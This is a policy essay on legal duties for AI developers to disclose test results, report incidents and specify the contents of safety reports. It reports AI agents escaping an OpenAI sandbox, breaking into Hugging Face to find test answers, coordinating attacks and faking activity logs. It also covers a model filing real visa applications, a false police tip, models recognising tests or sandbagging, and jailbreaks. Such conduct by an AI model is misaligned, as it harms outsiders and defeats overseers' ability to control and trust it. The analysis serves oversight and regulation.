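The words "always material" avoid the problem in *Escobar*, where the government's label was only one piece of evidence of materiality. A developer can often satisfy item (a) in one sentence, such as "The model failed seven earlier versions of this test." The list covers only facts that would matter in almost any report and leaves the full contents of reports to separate rules.

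A legislature adding this definition to SB 53 should limit it to statements and omissions, because the act also uses "material" in other ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or enormous damage. Here "material" refers to how serious the risk is, and "materially" to how much the developer's activities contribute to the harm, rather than to whether a fact matters to a reader.

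The overlap could also let a developer argue that a 3% chance of a dangerous ability isn't a "material risk", so a misleading statement about that ability isn't about catastrophic risk. But the omitted result could be what would have shown that the risk was material. The act's ban should therefore explicitly cover statements about whether a catastrophic risk exists, including statements that the risk is too small to count.

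## Deciding when silence breaks the law

A developer can lawfully keep even an obviously material fact secret. Suppose it voluntarily tests a model for biological-weapons skills, gets an alarming result and never mentions the subject to anyone. It has told no half-truth. American law generally lets people keep quiet unless they have a duty to speak, and in *Macquarie* the Supreme Court declined to treat silence as a half-truth even where a separate regulation required disclosure. Anyone who wants such results disclosed therefore has to write that duty into law and decide how specific to make it.

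### Answering officials without volunteering

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, may seem to cover silence already. Besides banning false statements to the federal government, the statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered how far the ban on concealment extends in *United States v. Safavian* (2008).

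David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, when the lobbyist Jack Abramoff invited him on a golf trip to Scotland. Safavian asked the agency's ethics lawyers whether he could accept the flight and told them that Abramoff had no business with the agency. He didn't mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two properties the agency controlled. He left this out again when an investigator later asked about the trip. A jury convicted him of concealment and other offenses.

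Prosecutors argued that someone who starts talking to officials to get a decision out of them must disclose all the relevant facts. The court disagreed and overturned the concealment convictions. It observed that lawyers routinely advise clients to answer questions truthfully and volunteer nothing, and it couldn't believe that following this advice was a crime. Concealment required a legal duty to disclose, and earlier cases had found one in specific requirements to disclose specific information. The government's ethics rules did mention full disclosure, but only as a condition for an employee who wanted to rely on the advice as a defence. (A second jury later convicted Safavian of obstruction and false statements.)

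AI developers often talk to officials voluntarily, in briefings or while sharing test results. A developer that briefs a federal agency on its model's hacking skills but leaves out its biology results is in roughly Safavian's position. Under that decision, Congress could change this by specifically requiring the biology results, because hiding them could then be a crime under § 1001. That wouldn't help California, because the statute protects the federal government, not state offices.

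### When an old statement goes bad

A developer may have to correct or update its earlier statements. A duty to correct applies to a statement that was wrong when made, and a duty to update applies to one that was right at the time but that later events made wrong. In securities cases, American courts broadly accept the duty to correct but disagree about the duty to update.

Abbott Laboratories filed an annual report on March 9, 1999. Eight days later, the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter threatening serious consequences over manufacturing problems. Abbott did not announce the letter and later agreed to pay $100 million. In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), the Seventh Circuit rejected the investors' claim that Abbott should have revised its report. Judge Easterbrook noted that Abbott could not have described the letter on March 9 because it had not yet been sent. In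 his view, securities law relies on periodic reports and doesn't require companies to disclose news continuously.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, had been more demanding in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had told investors that it meant to keep its debt in the upper 60s as a percentage of total capital. It then negotiated a $1.7 billion purchase of the drinks company Snapple, which pushed that figure to about 80%. The court thought a jury could find that Quaker should have updated its guideline once it expected the purchase to raise its debt above that range. But that same year the court refused to impose such a duty for ordinary earnings forecasts.

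A system card might truthfully state in March, "No outside tester has broken our safeguards," and then someone might break them in May. Under *Gallagher*, the developer could wait for its next report, and the next system card may not come until it releases another model. *Weiner* might not help the regulator, because the system card's sentence describes the past, while Quaker's guideline described what the company intended to do. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish changes to their safety frameworks but sets no such deadline for updating a system card whose facts have changed.

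A duty to correct only false statements also leaves gaps. It wouldn't cover the virology scores in OpenAI's o3 report, which were accurate but gave readers the wrong impression from the start. An AI disclosure law should require developers to correct misleading impressions as well as wrong figures.

### Industries where silence is already a breach

Some regulators have long required companies to volunteer information. In the 1970s, Virginia's main electricity company failed to tell federal regulators about evidence of a geological fault beneath the North Anna nuclear power station, which it was building. The Atomic Energy Act penalised a "material false statement" and didn't mention omissions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still fined the company partly for what it had left out, and the Fourth Circuit upheld this in *Virginia Electric v. NRC* (1978), accepting that the Commission couldn't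 protect the public without full information. A court that followed *Thompson* might read "false" more narrowly today.

The Commission has since put the duty in writing in 10 CFR 50.9, which requires the information a nuclear licensee gives it to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A licensee must also report, within two working days, information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. Because this second rule covers only information the licensee has identified as significant, it protects a company whose engineers honestly missed a danger, but it also gives managers a reason to avoid writing down that a finding is significant.

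British financial regulation has a test that managers can't avoid in this way. Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a firm to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". In early 2010 the insurer Prudential was negotiating to buy AIA, a large Asian life insurer, and didn't tell its regulator because it feared leaks. Two weeks before its supervisors learned of the deal from the press, they had asked Prudential about its plans for Asia and for raising capital. In 2013 the FCA's predecessor fined two Prudential companies a total of £30 million, £16 million of it under Principle 11. No rule specifically listed the AIA talks as something to report, but Prudential could hardly have thought its regulator wouldn't want to know about them.

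The UK's Insurance Act 2015 applies a similar idea to businesses buying insurance, who must give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk". They have to disclose every material circumstance that they know or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. In *Berkshire Assets v AXA* (2021), a property owner hadn't told its insurer that one of its directors faced criminal charges in Malaysia. The High Court in London let AXA refuse to pay for water damage, although the charges were unrelated to the damage. If the omission was honest and disclosure would only have raised the premium, the insurer reduces the payout in proportion, so a business that paid £10,000 for cover that should have cost £20,000 gets half its claim.

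The disclosure must also be "reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer". This bars a business from leaving unfavorable facts buried in thousands of unsorted pages, and is a useful precedent for a ban on obscuring material facts in AI reports.

Applied to the developer with the alarming biology test that nobody asked for, the rules would work out as follows.

| Rule | Would the developer have to disclose the result? |
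|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1001, on concealment | Only if some other rule specifically required it |
| 10 CFR 50.9, on notifying the regulator | Yes, once the developer had identified it as significant for public safety |
| FCA Principle 11 | Yes, if the regulator would reasonably expect to hear of it |
| Insurance Act 2015 | Yes, or enough to prompt the insurer to ask, but only before the contract begins |

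### What happened at Hugging Face

AI laws mostly list the events that a developer must report. The most serious test of those lists so far came in July 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block such attempts. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before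 OpenAI traced it to its own test.

OpenAI then allowed an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. As Pho recounts in Mission Local, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would need that information to decide when OpenAI should have spoken up.

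### Why California didn't require a report

SB 53's deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, apply only to critical safety incidents. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the four kinds of incident that count:

- Someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
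- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later explained to Mission Local that the act wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so the first three categories clearly didn't apply. Their narrowness was at least partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments had limited some of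 the categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

The fourth category is less clear. KQED reads the act as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed that evaluation to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, and faking activity logs is a different behaviour. One could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI outside any test of deception. The only remaining question would then be whether they had demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The METR and Redwood report came out after the hearing, so the official may not have known about the logs. A company can easily conclude that a rule this open to argument doesn't require it to report.

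The state would also have learned fairly little from a notice under SB 53. The notice must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, but the notice doesn't have to include the date of discovery, so an official couldn't tell from the required contents whether the notice was on time.

California later sued OpenAI over the breach (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), but a lawsuit is no substitute for an early warning. Laws in New York and Illinois won't improve the threshold much. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that both states' laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had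 clearly met it.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. The act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding. If they don't count, the office could be investigating the quality of a report that OpenAI didn't have to send.

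### Proposals after the breach

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to make developers monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would count only cases in which a model could get past an outside organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential data.

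The monitoring part of the proposal is valuable because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suspected that the request might also burden smaller competitors, and OpenAI described its new safeguards as costly. A bigger problem is that the proposal's wording fits the Hugging Face attack so closely that it could miss an incident in which a model harms outsiders without touching their secrets.

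Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argued that his earlier bill, SB 1047, was a better option and would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. The Governor's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve, and Newsom's November recommendations included wider incident reporting.

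The most complete proposal came from the research organisation GovAI, whose *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, since neither California's rules nor the EU's would have guaranteed one here. Developers would also have to preserve specified data and show that they had fixed what went wrong.

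### What Washington has demanded

No federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A model's alarming behaviour in a test may trigger neither requirement. A bill introduced in Congress would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

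In October the White House tried to fill the gap with a statement, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model had instructions to complete a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

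*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the response of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, which declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". But the statement didn't cite a statute, define an incident or specify a penalty. *Safavian* would probably be an obstacle for a prosecutor who relied on the statement to charge a silent company with concealment, because the court in that case looked for specific requirements to disclose specific information. AI companies may still comply for now, because few want to anger the White House.

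A week later, three federal agencies supplied some of the missing definitions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can occur during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary. The task force has also asked a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a process for companies to report incidents.

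The table applies three of these definitions to real and hypothetical events. Some of the answers are debatable.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Control incident |
| A model files visa applications on a live government site | No | Probably not, since anyone could use the form | Probably a control incident |
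| A model sends the police a false tip about a murder | No | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| An agent tries to leave its sandbox, and a monitor stops it | Almost certainly not | Unclear | Probably a near miss |

The false tip also comes from a real incident, in which an Anthropic model sent it to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a deadline that started when Anthropic discovered it would have done little to shorten the delay.

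Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these incidents as minimal. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That seems reasonable for a public report, provided officials get the names. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

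### Lists of triggers or a general duty

With a list of triggers, an engineer who finds something strange in the logs can tell whether the company has to report it. A list also gives a court the specific requirement that was missing in *Safavian*. But legislators can guess badly when they choose the triggers. California's list concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and the first serious incidents involved none of them. Once officials had said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, any developer with a similar incident had good reason to think it could stay silent.

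The trouble with waiting for harm is that harm depends partly on luck. The agents that escaped from OpenAI went looking for test answers, but agents with another goal might have broken into a hospital. Suppose that one escape in 50 injures someone. The chance that 20 independent escapes would all pass without an injury, and so without a single report, is

(1 − 1/50)²⁰ ≈ 67%

If developers had to report escapes only when they caused harm, a regulator would most likely still know nothing after 20 escapes. The regulator could start looking for common causes after two or three if developers had to report every one. Reporting triggers should therefore describe what the model did or nearly did, and the amount of harm should determine how urgent the report is.

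Reports of near misses could overwhelm a small office, though. If monitors blocked an attempted escape in one run out of every 1,000, a review as large as Anthropic's, which covered 141,006 test runs, would produce about 141 reports, most of little interest. A sensible rule would require individual reports only when a last safeguard or luck prevented an incident, and let developers report routine blocked attempts as totals in their quarterly summaries.

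Another objection is that near-miss reporting makes careful companies look bad. The developer with the best monitoring will find the most incidents, while one that barely looks can truthfully report none. Regulators face the same difficulty with developers that may or may not have run a test. Incident totals therefore need a denominator, such as the number of runs the developer monitored and their share of all its runs. Mandatory monitoring, as OpenAI proposed, would also help.

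A general duty like Principle 11 covers what the list leaves out. It would have covered the visa applications even if nobody had foreseen that a model would apply for a visa. It would also cover the alarming biology test, which isn't an incident. The worry is fair notice, since a company could be penalized for failing to guess what an official wanted to know. Hindsight makes this worse, as it does with materiality.

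It is also unclear how well Principle 11 would work outside financial regulation. The FCA supervises large banks and insurers continuously, and a firm that is unsure can call its supervisor. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. It has had little chance to form expectations about AI that developers could know, so a general duty would be weak there at first. But there is little downside to including one, and the office could make it clearer by publishing examples as cases arise. The FCA similarly gives firms examples of what Principle 11 covers, including significant failures in their systems or controls.

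The law should therefore include both the list and a general duty, and rely mainly on the list. A breach of the general duty should never lead to prison, and courts should judge it by what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

### A reporting rule for AI developers

The following rule would replace SB 53's categories of incident and add the missing duties to correct and update:

A developer must notify the regulator if one of its models, in training, testing, internal use or public use, takes a significant unauthorised action that gets past a limit on what the model may do or a means of supervising it; enters an outside organisation's systems, or takes a significant action that affects outsiders, without authorisation; deceives the developer about its own actions or tampers with records of them, unless a test was designed to elicit that deception; or would probably have done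 any of these things if a last safeguard or luck had not prevented it. The developer must also report any theft of a model's weights, and anything else it knows or should know about its models' risks that the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. The first notice is due within 72 hours after the developer has good reason to suspect the event, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger, and the developer must notify any affected outside organisation by the same deadline. The first notice must state when the event happened, when staff first noticed signs of it, when they recognised what it was, and what the developer does not yet know. If the developer learns something that materially changes a notice, it must tell the regulator within seven days. If it learns that a statement in a document required by law was materially false or misleading when made, or has become so, it must correct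 the statement within 15 days. This duty to correct lasts for as long as anyone inside or outside the company uses the model.

The 72-hour deadline, which matches those in New York and Illinois, is too short for a full investigation, so the first notice can be incomplete. When an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australia's Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Companies will be more willing to send early findings if the law doesn't treat a prompt update as proof that the first notice was misleading.

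The clock starts at reasonable suspicion so that a developer can't delay it by declining to reach a conclusion. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, before the Hugging Face attack. If what its staff saw then gave them good reason to suspect that agents were getting past their limits, the first notice would have been due several weeks before the break-in. The outside investigators couldn't determine whether staff had such reason, but paragraph (3) would have required OpenAI to give the regulator the dates.

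## Specifying what a safety report must contain

To win a case about a half-truth, a regulator has to show that the omitted fact was material and that the report was misleading without it. If the report has a required field for that fact, the regulator no longer has to prove most of this. A developer that wants to hide the fact has to leave the field blank, which anyone can see, or enter something false, which an investigator can check against the test logs.

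The recommended prohibition also needs a list of such fields, because its ban on pure omissions covers only facts that the law or the regulator calls for. But the list can't replace the general ban on misleading statements, since a developer could fill in every field accurately and still add a misleading summary.

### Models for the list

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how they elicited the model's abilities, how many runs they did and how uncertain the results are.

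The EU's Code of Practice has a wider scope. Developers of general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each of their most powerful models. The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

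Two papers from 2026 fill some of the gaps. Charnock and colleagues list questions about the models that companies use internally, such as how long the models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers who publish safety claims attach an inventory of them, giving each claim's scope, the evidence needed to check it and who may see that evidence.

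Current reports fall well short of this. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index on which developers averaged 40 out of 100. Six, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about their models.

The table lists the fields a law should require. The last column shows what a developer could send to the regulator in confidence, as long as it publishes the rest.

| Required field | Misleading practice it blocks | What can go to the regulator alone |
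|---|---|---|
| Every test planned and run | Selected results and missing denominators | Test questions and dangerous answers |
| Elicitation effort | Presenting a weak test as proof of inability | Prompts and tools that raise dangerous performance |
| Differences between the tested and the released model | Reporting results from a different model | Details of training and design |
| Signs that the model recognised tests | Presenting behaviour under test as behaviour in use | Detection methods and full transcripts |
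| Results that point the other way | Burying bad news | Working attacks on safeguards |
| Departures from the safety framework | Quietly dropping or reinterpreting a commitment | Security details |
| What outside evaluators could see and publish | Implying a more thorough outside check than took place | Their confidential findings |
| Redactions, with reasons | Hiding the fact that something is missing | The removed text |

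### Every test planned and run

STREAM helps readers understand a test the developer chose to report, but it wouldn't reveal seven failed versions the developer left out. The Code of Practice goes a little further by requiring at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which stops a developer from showing only flattering transcripts. A safety report must still include a complete list of tests, including those the developer planned and then dropped.

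OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows why denominators belong in the report. The model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. OpenAI disclosed that it had run only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. If the model would have failed all six of the others, its score on the full test would have been

(0.90 × 34 + 0) / 40 = 76.5%

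and if it would have solved all six, 91.5%. Without the disclosure, a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the score could be off by so much.

How a developer combines attempts also matters. In its simulated network attacks, OpenAI recorded a pass if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model that always succeeds gets a pass, but a model that succeeds in only 10% of trials would also get one about 81% of the time. Counting a single success makes sense for measuring what an attacker could achieve, since attackers can retry. But OpenAI considers consistency one of the three skills behind severe cyberattacks, so readers would have learned more from the number of successes than from the word "pass".

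A full version of this field could read:

> For each risk that its safety framework covers, the developer must list every test that it planned or ran on the model or on an earlier version of it, including any test that it changed, abandoned or left out of its conclusions. A "test" is any exercise whose result could reasonably affect a judgement about the risk, whatever the developer calls it. A trial run to check that the software works is not a test unless it produces such a result. For each test, the developer must state what the test measures, and what result it decided beforehand would be a cause for concern, or that it decided on none. It must state how many versions of the test it ran, the date and result of each, and what it changed between them. It must state how many tasks or prompts the test contains, how many of them it ran, and the reason for any difference. It must also state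 how many attempts the model had at each task, how many succeeded, how it turned them into a score, and the range of uncertainty around the result and how it calculated that range. If it planned a test but did not run it, it must give the reason. If it does not know an answer or has nothing to report on any of these points, it must say so and explain why. The developer may send test questions and dangerous answers to the regulator alone, but it must publish the number of versions and their results.

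The developer that failed seven versions and passed the eighth would have to list all eight under (b). The definition of "test" is meant to stop the developer from calling the seven failures pilot runs. Items (c) to (e) give the regulator the numbers it needs for statistical checks.

### Elicitation effort

A score shows what the model did with the help the testers gave it. The report should therefore state which tools the model had, how long it could work, how many attempts it got, whether the testers trained it for the task, and what they did when it refused or gave up.

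None of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues examined described this fully. Practice seems to have improved since then, at least in places. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card describes the work of the security company Irregular in useful detail. Irregular allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge, gave it web search and restarted it when it asked for hints or gave up.

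A safety report should list refusals separately and say how the developer scored them. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-thinking fully or partly refused to answer 30% of the questions, which made it look less capable than it was. OpenAI explained this and said that it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A developer that counted them as failures without disclosing it could make a capable model look safe.

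The field should also require results at two or more levels of effort. If a model solves 10% of the tasks with one hour per task and 25% with four hours, the score is still rising and someone with more time would probably get further. If it solves 10% at both levels, the developer has a better case that the model can't do much more. This requires more testing, but it's hard to judge a claim of inability without it.

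### The model tested and the model released

The Code of Practice requires developers to describe the versions of a model and how they differ. STREAM asks for the exact version that produced each result. A law should require developers to report both, along with the safeguards active during each test and any change to the model after testing.

OpenAI did fairly well here with GPT-5.3-Codex. It disclosed that Irregular and Apollo Research had tested "near-final" versions, that the people attacking its cybersecurity monitor had worked with earlier models, and that it had changed the monitor's settings several times during the attacks. OpenAI thought newer versions of the model were unlikely to change the results much, but it disclosed enough for a regulator to challenge that judgment.

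A dispute over Google's Deep Think mode shows why a safety report should state which model version it covers. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google updated the mode in February 2026, after which it scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. If Google had been required to disclose the version number, Gallagher would not have had to infer this.

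Many of a company's riskiest uses of a model may happen before release. The Code of Practice calls for a description of how developers use a model internally, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock et al.). Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what this description should contain. SB 53's quarterly summaries should therefore name each model in internal use, the tasks it does, how long it runs unsupervised and which safeguards apply. They should also state how much of this activity the company monitors. OpenAI disclosed that it monitored all internal Codex use that went through standard software, but that this monitoring happened after the fact and so couldn't prevent harm.

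### Signs that the model recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the model often suspected it was being tested, even if nothing shows that the suspicion changed its behaviour. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour, but the model suspected a test in 960 of them. Only the other 40 runs show what the model does when it suspects nothing. If all 1,000 runs counted, a misbehaviour rate above 0.3% would be unlikely, because a model with that rate would misbehave at least once in about 95% of such experiments. With 40 runs, the same reasoning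 makes only rates above about 7% unlikely. "We saw no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs" would be true, but it would make the model sound over 20 times safer than the relevant evidence shows.

The report should state how often the model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested, how the developer looked for those signs, and whether the model behaved differently when it showed them. Existing reports are often vaguer. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, for example, doesn't report how often Apollo Research saw the model underperform on purpose or reason about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

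This field will be hard to fill in well. Developers detect suspicion mostly by reading a model's written reasoning. The UK institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A count of written suspicions is therefore a minimum, and it could fall because the model has stopped writing them down. The developer should have to disclose any training that might have had this effect. A regulator should treat a low count as reassuring only if other evidence supports it, such as similar behaviour in tests that closely resemble real use.

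### Contrary results, outside evaluators and redactions

The rule for risk judgements already requires developers to put the strongest contrary evidence beside each judgement. Since a developer may have more than one important contrary result, the report should also list them all in a separate field.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows why their position matters. OpenAI accepted the risk of undiscovered universal jailbreaks (methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests), mainly because it thought they would be hard to find. It also expected to detect and ban people who used them. Earlier in the card, it reported that the UK institute had developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak worked on about 78% of the requests in a test set. OpenAI's own recruits spent 1,375 hours searching and found six complete universal jailbreaks.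 OpenAI disclosed all of this, but someone who read only its conclusion about the remaining risk would not have learned that skilled testers had developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

When a developer mentions an outside evaluator, readers tend to assume a fuller check than may have taken place. METR and Redwood Research, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack but had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response. A reader who didn't know this might assume that they had found nothing wrong with the response. The report should therefore state which version the evaluator tested, for how long, with which safeguards, and whether it could see the model's reasoning, test logs and internal documents. It should also say who paid and whether the developer could block or edit the evaluator's findings. The Code of Practice already calls for a description of evaluators' access and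 for their reports, where these are available.

A single sentence about "security-sensitive information" could probably satisfy SB 53's rule on redactions, even if it covered 50 separate cuts. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that key parts of the risk report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview remain redacted, although they consider that release an example of the most cooperative disclosure available. A proper log would list each cut's location, length, subject and reason, along with who outside the company has seen the full text. It should also record, yes or no, whether the removed material would make a reasonable reader more worried, so that a developer could keep a dangerous detail secret without hiding that it is bad news.

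### Two disputes about departures from a framework

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a loosely worded framework makes it hard to tell whether a developer has broken the law. In 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and both disputes depended on wording.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the watchdog's claim that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

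OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It acknowledged in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could be read to mean that every High model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove this and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's side, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

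OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation with the model, because critics could then challenge it. But OpenAI had weak evidence about autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, and admitted it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. For cybersecurity, OpenAI had treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that rating out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, even its own interpretation would probably have required the safeguards.

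The second accusation came in September. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53 and the Code of Practice. It names four categories of risk, including loss of control, and describes three tiers of severity for each category except harmful manipulation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, partly by failing to publish the loss-of-control assessments it had promised.

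OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the new document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI could perhaps answer that the older framework covers AI self-improvement, which the new document treats as a source of that risk, but self-improvement is only part of the loss-of-control category.

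Each side can find support in the new framework. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. But it also wrote that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it promised to publish only "details" of its assessments, in system cards "or in other reporting". Readers can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private or didn't assign any. Its position seems weaker on publication, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments whatever their frameworks say.

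No court or regulator appears to have ruled on either accusation. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August, but the rewrite followed a new model's advances in hacking, so it isn't clear that the dispute contributed much. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and says the department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law.

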